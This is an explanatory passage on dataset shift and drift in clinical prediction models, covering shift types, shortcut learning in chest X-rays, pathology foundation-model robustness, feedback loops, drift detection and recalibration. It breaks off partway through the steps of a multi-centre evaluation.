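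Acquisition shift is a difference in equipment or protocol that changes P(X | Z), where Z is the patient's true condition. For example, two scanners can produce different colours from the same tissue slide. The measurement heterogeneity that Luijken and colleagues studied is an acquisition shift in a single input. Acquisition shift often changes P(Y | X) as well as P(X). When a blood analyser reads 0.5 too high, a recorded value of 2 no longer corresponds to the same risk. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) is therefore often too optimistic in treating scanner differences as covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not.

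Annotation shift means that hospitals label the same outcome differently. For example, when radiologists grade hip osteoarthritis from X-rays, one hospital may give a borderline joint a higher grade than another would. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) writes this as a change in P(Y | X). In *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) objects that a new scanner can also change P(Y | X). That paper instead defines annotation shift as a change in P(Y_label | Y_true), the probability of each label given the true state. This definition is more exact but harder to use, because hospitals rarely know the true state.

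Practice shift arises when hospitals treat similar patients differently and the treatment changes the outcome. If A stands for the treatment, the risk is an average over the treatments that patients might get:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A) × P(A | X)

In a practice shift, P(A | X) differs between hospitals. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain high lactate deteriorate without early antibiotics and 10% with them. At a hospital that treats half of these patients early, 20% deteriorate, compared with 12% at a hospital that treats 90% early. A model trained at the first hospital predicts 20% at the second, even if the patients, the analysers and the definition of deterioration are identical.

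*Causality matters in medical imaging* does not list treatment separately, but it adds manifestation shift, in which the same disease takes a different physical form. It also uses the direction of causation to distinguish shifts in case mix from shifts in prevalence. Age and smoking help cause heart attacks, so an older population is a shift in case mix, which then changes how many people have heart attacks. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so a shift in its prevalence changes the images.

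### Sicker patients or a newer scanner

Suppose a model reduces each chest X-ray to a density score x and uses it to estimate the risk of pneumonia. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 20% of patients have pneumonia. Scores have a mean of 0 in patients without pneumonia and 1 in patients with it, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The correct log-odds of pneumonia are x − 1.89, and the average score across all patients is 0.2.

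A second hospital has sicker patients and a newer scanner, and its average score is 0.5. At least three explanations fit that average exactly. The model gives a patient with a score of 0.5 a risk of 20%, but the patient's actual risk depends on which explanation is correct.

| What has changed at the second hospital | Patients with pneumonia | Average score | Actual risk when the model predicts 20% |
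|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is more common | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| The scanner adds 0.3 to every score | 20% | 0.5 | 16% |
| Pneumonia is more advanced, with a mean score of 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 | 4% |

The model's predictions are far too low for this patient in one case and too high in the other two. If staff raise every prediction because they believe pneumonia has become more common, but the real cause is the scanner, they make the error worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that recalibration often corrects a prevalence shift, but only if no other shift is present, and that methods that work against acquisition shift fail when prevalence has changed.

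Knowing patients' outcomes would help identify a prevalence shift, because a hospital where 50% of patients have pneumonia is easy to tell from one where 20% do. But outcomes often arrive late, and an annotation shift can look like a prevalence shift if the second hospital's radiologists label more borderline shadows as pneumonia. A real hospital may also have several shifts at once.

Ianatchkova combines three checks. The first trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart from the inputs alone, and the second compares how often each label occurs. The third trains a model at each hospital and tests both models at both hospitals. If one hospital defines a label more strictly, the two models should err in opposite directions when each is tested at the other hospital. In simulations with 5,000 patients per hospital, this difference in labelling (annotation shift) clearly produced opposite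 errors, while a difference in how common the condition was (prevalence shift) had a much smaller effect.

However, when an acquisition shift affected the feature that carried the information about the disease, the result partly resembled the reversal, although the labelling had not changed. Ianatchkova concludes that the data alone cannot identify the cause in such a case. A hospital could get outside evidence by imaging a few patients on both scanners, or by asking radiologists from both hospitals to read the same X-rays.

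### Avoidable and inherent causes of failed transfer

Some failures at a new hospital come from development mistakes that went unnoticed at the original hospital. An overfitted model relies on patterns that occurred in its training data by chance, and those patterns will be absent elsewhere.

Information that doctors would not have when they use the model can also leak into the training data. Suppose a sepsis model is trained on each septic patient's record up to the onset of sepsis, but on the whole stay of every other patient. Coming off a ventilator then becomes a sign that the patient will not get sepsis, because it tends to happen near the end of a stay. Data can also leak between the training and test sets. The data for CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, were at first divided by image, so X-rays of one patient could appear in both sets. The developers corrected this, but the model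 still transferred poorly to other hospitals.

Mismatched definitions are another avoidable cause. Two hospitals may record the same blood test under different codes, and differing definitions of sepsis have reduced the measured accuracy of sepsis models.

A model's predictions can also be correct for the care patients received but wrong for the care its users are considering. A model from 1997 predicted death from pneumonia among patients receiving the usual hospital care, and its developers hoped to use it to choose patients who could safely go home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. They would have been in much more danger if sent home.

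Careful development cannot remove other causes, which are inherent in how hospitals produce data. Diet, genes and exposure to pollutants or medicines vary from place to place, and so does the frequency of the diseases they cause. Hospitals also record disease only indirectly, through test results, images, prescriptions and billing codes, which all depend on local equipment, staff and routines. If a model had data on every true cause and effect of a disease, the identity of the hospital would add no information. Because the model has only the records, it also learns patterns that come from the hospital's own practices.

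No experiment seems to have measured how much of the failure comes from avoidable causes and how much from inherent ones. The distinction still matters, because better development fixes the avoidable causes, while the inherent ones require some adaptation to each hospital.

One way to limit that adaptation is to divide the model in two, as De Fauw and colleagues did for scans of the retina. One network converted the raw scan into a map of tissue layers, and another used the map to recommend how urgently the patient needed a specialist. Recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of patients scanned on the original type of scanner and 46% of those scanned on another type. After the researchers retrained only the first network on the new scanner's images, the error rate for that scanner was about 3%. The approach worked because people can see and label the layers of the retina, whereas most of what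 lies between a patient's disease and a ward's records is much harder to label.

### How a network learned to recognise the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that predicts the outcome in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

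A neural network trained to identify which institution an X-ray came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped predict it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained to detect pneumonia at both institutions reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

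To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues trained the network on subsets of the images in which they varied that difference. When pneumonia was equally common at both training sites, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those sites. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one of them, accuracy rose at the training sites but not in Indiana. Testing on held-out images from the training sites would therefore have made the network that relied more on the shortcut look better.

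### Stains, scanners and the robustness index

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains pink and purple and then scans. Laboratories use different dyes and staining times, and scanners differ in colour, sharpness and compression, so every centre's images have a recognisable look. Most new pathology software starts from a foundation model, a large network that has learned from many unlabelled images. The model turns each small image, or tile, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for a task such as detecting tumours.

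If the embeddings reflect biology, tiles of the same kind of tissue should lie close together wherever they come from. The robustness index measures whether they do. The current version works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every tile in a collection from several centres.
2. For each tile, find the k tiles with the most similar embeddings, excluding tiles from the same slide.
3. Count the neighbours with the same biology from another centre (SO), and those with different biology from the same centre (OS). Ignore neighbours that match on both or on neither, because they cannot show which of the two brought the tiles together.
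4. Add up the counts over all tiles and compute SO / (SO + OS).

With 300 neighbours of the SO kind and 100 of the OS kind, the index is 0.75. A value of 1 means that all of these neighbours match on biology rather than centre, and 0 means the reverse.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the index in a different form. They took the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, so a score above 1 meant that cancer type had more influence than centre. They used 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five centres. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor, Phikon, at 0.84.

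A simple classifier could identify the centre from these models' embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 69% to 83% for the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues examined tiles whose cancer type a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong, along with the neighbours that caused the errors. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre as the tile, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

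Kömen and colleagues later applied the current version of the index to 20 models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, so they cannot be compared with Virchow2's earlier 1.2. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69.

The size of the network seems to matter less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology models on groups of tiles chosen to look unlike the training tiles. AUROC fell by an average of 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the data set, and its correlation with the number of parameters was only 0.22. The largest drop was partly due to an inflated starting AUROC, because some patients in that data set had images in both the ordinary training and test sets.

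### Correcting the differences

Older remedies alter the image. Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a reference, and colour augmentation trains the model on randomly recoloured copies. Neither fully corrects for differences in scanner resolution or compression, and recolouring may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. Another approach adjusts the embeddings afterwards so that those from different centres have similar statistics. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with such a correction and still found that accuracy dropped between centres.

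Hospitals may not need to correct perfectly for differences in staining and scanners. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

Two papers from 2026 instead describe retraining the foundation models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, July 2026) reported that brief further training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63. On one data set from five centres, Phikon-v2's embeddings had clustered by centre, regardless of cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered by whether the tile contained cancer and hardly at all by centre, although none of the five centres had supplied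 training data.

Filiot and colleagues also report a 43% increase in overall performance, a figure based on the models' rankings on three sets of tasks. The underlying scores changed much less. For example, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The paper does not describe the training method, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

The November paper, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), describes a method called SPECTRA. The training images show the same tissue under ten staining protocols and five scanners. At each step, the software takes a tile and 900 candidates from a different combination of stain and scanner. One candidate shows the same spot in the tissue, and training pulls its embedding towards that of the first tile and pushes the other 899 away.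 All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the model cannot use either to find the match.

SPECTRA raised the index of seven models from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91. The developers used the same index to decide when to stop training, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. The AUROC on 38 separate classification tasks is better evidence, and it rose by 0.009 to 0.038 for all seven models.

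But calibration got worse for four of the seven. The index cannot detect this because it measures only which tiles lie close together. The paper also cites an experiment in which Thiringer and colleagues scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUROC stayed largely stable while calibration shifted, as it did when the blood analyser read too high.

### Whether recognising the hospital must harm predictions

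A model may be able to recognise the hospital without using that information in its predictions. In one of Ianatchkova's simulations, the second hospital's data differed strongly in a feature unrelated to the disease. A classifier could easily tell the hospitals apart, but a model trained at one remained about as accurate at the other. Accuracy fell substantially only when that feature also contained information about the label, as the appearance of Mount Sinai X-rays did in Zech and colleagues' data.

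Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven foundation models on prostate cancer grading and measured how accurately each model's embeddings identified the slide a tile came from. HistoEncoder was the most accurate both at identifying the slide (90.3%) and at grading tiles from unseen slides (59.7%). Virchow2 was less accurate on both tasks, at 81.0% and 47.2%. The study used nine slides from one institution, so it concerns differences between slides, not between hospitals. HistoEncoder may have led because it was trained specifically on prostate tissue.

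The best evidence on the other side comes from Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They point out that the robustness index ignores any tile whose nearest neighbours include none of the informative kinds. On their main data set, this excluded more than half of the tiles for every model. Their alternative searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours of each kind, and compares the average distances:

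margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

A positive margin means that tiles with the same biology from other centres are closer than tiles with different biology from the same centre.

All 20 pathology models encoded both the centre, which a simple classifier identified with 91% to 100% accuracy, and the biology, at 93% to 99%. The models differed in whether centre or biology dominated. The share of tiles without a positive margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L, although both models distinguished tumour from normal tissue very well.

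Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre and the diagnosis were increasingly correlated, to encourage reliance on this shortcut. Models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three data sets. The correlations were weaker at centres absent from the training data, at 0.64 to 0.85. The more accurately a classifier could identify the centre, the lower the margin tended to be. A model that encodes the centre very strongly is therefore more likely to fail when the training data link centre and diagnosis, although encoding the centre is not harmful in itself.

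Links between site and diagnosis are common. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that many pathology models are trained on, gives each combination of institution and cancer type its own site code. A model that can identify an image's site code can therefore infer the cancer type without recognising the tumour.

Removing the hospital's signature has risks too. De Jong and colleagues argue that it probably cannot be removed cleanly, because hospitals treat different patients, so their signatures overlap with real differences in disease. After SPECTRA's fine-tuning, accuracy on one set of tiles from the Cancer Genome Atlas fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. The models may have lost either a shortcut or useful biological information. Their gains on the 38 other tasks make a lost shortcut somewhat more plausible, but the tasks differ too much to settle the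 question.

Whether the signature is worth keeping also depends on where doctors will use the model. Radiologists want to know who ordered an X-ray and why. If a third of the X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and almost none do at another, using the source makes the model's predictions at those two hospitals more accurate while the difference lasts. At a hospital that supplied no training data, the model can only treat the images as if they came from a hospital that did.

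## How data change over time within one hospital

A model that suits the patients a hospital treats this year may not suit those it treats next year. Most things that differ between hospitals can also change over time within one hospital. How easily staff can notice this data drift depends largely on how fast it happens.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Sudden drift starts on a particular day. For example, new record software might store vital signs only after a nurse signs them off, so every reading reaches the model an hour late. Gradual drift builds up over months, and recurring drift comes and goes, as influenza does each winter.

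| Cause | Usual pace | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| New record software | Sudden | Which inputs reach the model, and how late |
| New laboratory assay | Sudden | The values of one test |
| New guideline or disease definition | Sudden on paper, often gradual on the ward | Treatment, or which patients count as having the disease |
| Pandemic | Sudden, then recurring in waves | Patients, tests and treatment together |
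| Winter infections | Recurring | How common each disease is |
| The model's own effect on care | Gradual, with a jump at each retraining | Recorded outcomes |

In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that models trained on the old definition perform erratically when tested against the new one.

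A pandemic can change many aspects of a hospital's data at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because the pattern of alerts had changed. The end of an emergency can also cause drift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

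Comparing this month's data with last month's will reveal a sudden change but can miss a gradual one, which is easier to see against a fixed reference period. For recurring drift, the same month of the previous year is a fairer comparison.

### How a model spoils its own training data

The last cause in the table is the strangest, because it is strongest when the model works. For a ward model that uses lactate, the loop runs as follows:

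1. The model flags a patient with a high lactate, who really is likely to deteriorate.
2. Staff watch the patient closely and treat early, and the patient recovers.
3. The hospital's records now link a high lactate with a good outcome.
4. Developers retrain the model on these records, and it learns a smaller weight for lactate.
5. The new model does not flag the next such patient, who may miss the treatment that saved the first.

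In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022; published in a medical journal in 2023) simulated how using a model changes the data on which it is later retrained. They divided intensive care records from a Boston hospital into ten equal periods and trained a model on the first to predict death, with a threshold that gave 90% sensitivity. In the next period, they changed a set share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted to survivors, as if the warning had saved them. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

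When the warnings saved 5% of these patients, a single retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Specificity averaged 0.60 across all the retrainings if the model had no effect on care, 0.48 if it saved 5% and 0.41 if it saved half.

The drop is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes. The main simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die. At the sensitivity and specificity above, the warnings would save four or five of them, while about four others would die from neglect. Those four would have had some of the lowest predicted risks, so their deaths would lower the AUROC far more than a few extra survivors with high predicted risks would. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining impaired the models even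 without neglect, but these figures combine the two effects.

A model can also spoil the data for other models. In a second simulation, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data had followed an acute kidney injury. Preventing half of the injuries that a kidney model predicted removed 185 of these deaths from the records. A new mortality model trained on the changed records had an AUROC of 0.83 instead of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. In a third simulation, two models ran at the same time, and acting on one model's warning changed the patient's condition before staff had read the other's. When staff acted on 75% of warnings, 25% to 30% of the predictions were out of date.

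Such loops also occur outside simulations. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe one that Day and colleagues found in a system already in clinical use. The system had influenced how staff classified results, and its next version was trained with those classifications as the correct answers.

### Why a successful model can look worse

Even if nobody retrains the model, its effect on care distorts any later check of its accuracy. The ward model in the earlier example flags 200 of 1,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 60% (30 of 50 deteriorations) and a positive predictive value of 15%. If staff prevent 15 of those 30 deteriorations, the records contain 35 deteriorations, of which the model flagged 15. Its sensitivity now appears to be 43% and its positive predictive value 7.5%, although the model is as good as before.

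Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = recorded value + (share of all patients saved / share of all patients flagged)

In the example, 1.5% of patients were saved and 20% were flagged, so the corrected value is 7.5% + (1.5% / 20%), or 15%. It is hard to know how many patients the alerts saved, because researchers have to estimate how well the treatment works from ordinary records. That requires data on everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The correction worked in simulations, where Ansari and colleagues knew the right answer. A hospital could instead withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy in that group, but this becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the model.

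The distortion can also make a model look better. Suppose doctors give less intensive treatment to patients whom a model rates as unlikely to survive. More of those patients then die, which makes the predictions look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients in this way and still rank patients well. It also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and so has been useless for decisions. Some loss of calibration after deployment may therefore mean that the model has improved outcomes.

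### Four models followed for up to two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Together, the models made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C helps outpatient doctors reach a diagnosis from laboratory results and other records. System D uses CT and MRI scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each table cell gives the value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

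| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed this change. In the later period, System A's calibration intercept was −0.36. Taken at face value, this means that a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 7%.

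System D does not fit well with Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration fails first. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, more than any other system's, while its calibration slope fell the least.

Kopanitsa then compared each system's calibration slope over time with possible causes. In System A, when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower. The figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for changes in patient demographics. System B showed a similar pattern. In System D, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available at all (0.37). In pooled analyses that left out one system at a time, measures of data supply explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

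Systems A and B were increasingly missing recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not yet completed. These gaps rose before or along with the loss of calibration. Software can count missing inputs as soon as the model runs, but outcomes took one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C.

The study covers four anonymised systems at one organisation, so other researchers cannot trace a decline to a particular software update or change of routine. The links are associations, and any two quantities that drift steadily for two years will correlate, even if neither causes the other. The pooled analysis includes a term for time, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

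Staff also acted on the predictions, and if treatment prevented the outcome, the predicted risks would look too high, as they did here. Two details suggest that this was not the main cause. In System A, the share of patients with the outcome barely varied (8.7% to 9.1%), so the predicted risks probably rose. System C also lost calibration, but it helps doctors identify a disease that patients already have, so acting on its predictions could hardly prevent that disease.

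### Stable accuracy and more alerts in two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found much less decline at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The researchers trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital on data from earlier years, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. None of the six AUROCs changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic.

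Calibration shifted for some models, most visibly for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect the outcome labels explain the difference. Sepsis and delirium labels came from the codes staff enter at discharge, and coding habits change, whereas kidney injury labels followed fixed criteria based largely on laboratory values.

At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share who had sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts for the other two conditions also became more common. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer records, which contained more observations per patient. Records also grew longer at the heart centre, but alert rates there stayed flat.

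Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models remained equally useful because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit combines true and false alarms in a single number:

net benefit = true alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the alert threshold, which was 2.67% for sepsis at the community hospital, so one false alarm counts 0.027 times as much as one true alarm. The roughly five extra alerts per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit about as much as missing 0.15 sepsis patients would. This change is small, but staff received 45% more alerts, and people who see too many false alarms may stop responding to them.

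The results may differ from Kopanitsa's partly because of study design. The German researchers made their predictions from the complete record at the end of each stay, when late results had already arrived, whereas Kopanitsa used only the data available at the time of each prediction. The German test was also retrospective, so no alert could influence the outcomes.

### Detecting drift before the outcomes are known

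Because outcomes arrive late, researchers also look for drift in a model's inputs or predictions. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which measures whether two groups of patients differ by more than chance would explain. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity between two patients, for example

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2)

which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for very different ones. The test then works as follows:

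1. Take one group of patients from a reference period and another from a recent period.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of patients.
3. Compute MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.
4. Mix all the patients together, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again. Repeat this many times.
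5. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD² at least as large as the real one. Raise an alarm if it is below a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

Suppose three patients last year had lactate values of 1, 2 and 3, and three this year have values of 4, 5 and 6. The average similarity is 0.45 within each group and 0.10 between them, so MMD² is about 0.70. There are 20 ways to divide six patients into a first and a second group of three. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value that high, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The two years' values do not overlap, but the groups are too small for the test to detect the change.

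In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used this test on 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so one neural network condensed each image into 512 numbers. A second network, the diagnostic model being monitored, predicted the probability of each of 14 findings. The test was generally most sensitive when it used both sets of numbers.

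The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. The model's average AUROC hardly changed. The researchers also created artificial drift by adding patients of one kind to the recent group. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

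The test detected a 40% increase in male patients when each group had 4,000 images, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1, however large the increase. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and the model could be wrong throughout that time.

### Needless alarms and missed changes

A detector can wrongly raise an alarm about a harmless change, such as an influx of younger patients for whom the model is just as accurate. It is uncertain whether the COVID-19 alarm in Kore and colleagues' study was an example. The AUROC was stable, but none of the 14 findings was COVID-19 itself, and software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, which may also have changed during the pandemic.

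The opposite error is to miss a change in the meaning of an input because its distribution stays the same. In the earlier lactate example, suppose patients' risk falls from 20% to 12% because more of them get early antibiotics under a new guideline, rather than because the model moves to another hospital. Patients arrive with the same lactate values as before, so the model's predictions also stay the same. The model now overestimates the risk, but no test on the inputs or predictions can detect this, however many patients it includes.

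*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mental health model deteriorated while tests for drift in its most important inputs all gave p-values well above 0.05. A detector that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the outcomes were available immediately. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

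In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to the model's predictions. At one hospital, it detected changes in how many D-dimer tests (for blood clots) and BNP tests (for heart failure) doctors ordered. These alarms were useful because the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

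Two of the hospitals also switched to a more sensitive assay for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the detector found no shift. Perhaps the model hardly relied on troponin, or perhaps the same result now implied a different risk and the detector missed it. Only data on patient outcomes could distinguish between these explanations. Detection also depends on the period examined. The detector found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day moving window.

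More recent work has focused on how often detectors raise false alarms. Testing each of the Toronto model's 91 inputs separately every day, with a p-value limit of 0.05, would produce four or five alarms a day even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0005 here. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that this correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift. The population stability index, another common measure, often raised false alarms when there were fewer than about 200 samples.

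*KAISEN* (2026) tested a control chart that adds up successive deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The chart detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three cohorts and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, so a single limit did not suit every cohort. In a smaller test, the highest limit eliminated false alarms but made the average delay about four times as long as the lowest limit did.

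Two newer methods aim to improve this trade-off. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that monitors disagreement between models instead of any difference in the data, so that harmless changes raise fewer alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a detector that continually updates its estimate of what is changing. It detected shifts faster than fixed detectors at the same false alarm rate, including in data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. Neither method can detect a change that does not affect the data it monitors, so hospitals still need to check outcomes, even when they arrive late.

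### Recalibration and retraining

Once staff have confirmed a harmful drift, they can retrain the model or only recalibrate its predictions:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Analysts estimate a and b from recent patients with known outcomes. They need far fewer patients than they would to build a new model, because they are estimating only two numbers. If b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC does not change. Recalibration could therefore have corrected the average error in System A's predictions, but not the fall in its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues recommend recalibration when only the calibration curve has changed, and retraining when the AUROC or the clinical usefulness has declined. If the cause is a broken data feed, repairing the feed is better than recalibrating or retraining.

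Retraining lets a model learn new relationships between inputs and outcomes, but it may improve predictions only slightly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Without retraining, the average error in the predicted number of beds needed per day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, although the AUROC was slightly higher than in the training data. Recalibration might have fixed much of that error, because the error was in the total number of beds and not in how the model ranked patients.

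In the Toronto study, updating the model when the detector found drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training on the previous 60 days of data gave the best results. Longer training made the model overfit to recent patients and lose what it had learned from earlier ones. Sixty days is also shorter than a season, so a model updated in winter may be less suitable by summer. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with the unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is barely better than chance.

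Both studies replayed old records, in which the model had not influenced anyone's care, so they measured the benefit of retraining without the feedback loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated. That loop affects recalibration too. In the ward example, 15% of flagged patients would deteriorate without extra care, but only 7.5% do once staff respond to the alerts. Recalibrating to the recorded outcomes would lower many of these patients' predicted risks below the 10% alert threshold, and they would lose the care that had protected them.

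Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for that patient, but the model relied on it too heavily. The other removed patients whose earlier predictions staff had acted on from the training data, which left fewer examples of the outcome. Neither fully restored the lost accuracy. Both require a record of which alerts staff acted on, so a hospital that plans to update a model should start keeping one on the first day of use.

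## How a multi-centre evaluation is designed and analysed

A multi-centre evaluation can show how accurate a model would be at different hospitals, which following one hospital over time cannot. The analysis has to estimate how much of the difference between the hospitals' results is real and how much is chance. Many studies with suitable data skip this step. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) cites a review of 50 multi-centre studies of cardiovascular risk prediction, in which 39 of the analyses ignored which centre each patient came from.

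### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose a team wants to test the ward model, which predicts deterioration within 24 hours, at ten hospitals. The work has seven steps:

1. Define the intended use: which patients the model is for, when it runs and what staff will do with the result.
2. Choose hospitals that differ in size, equipment and patients.
3. Freeze the model.
4. Map each hospital's inputs and outcome to common definitions.
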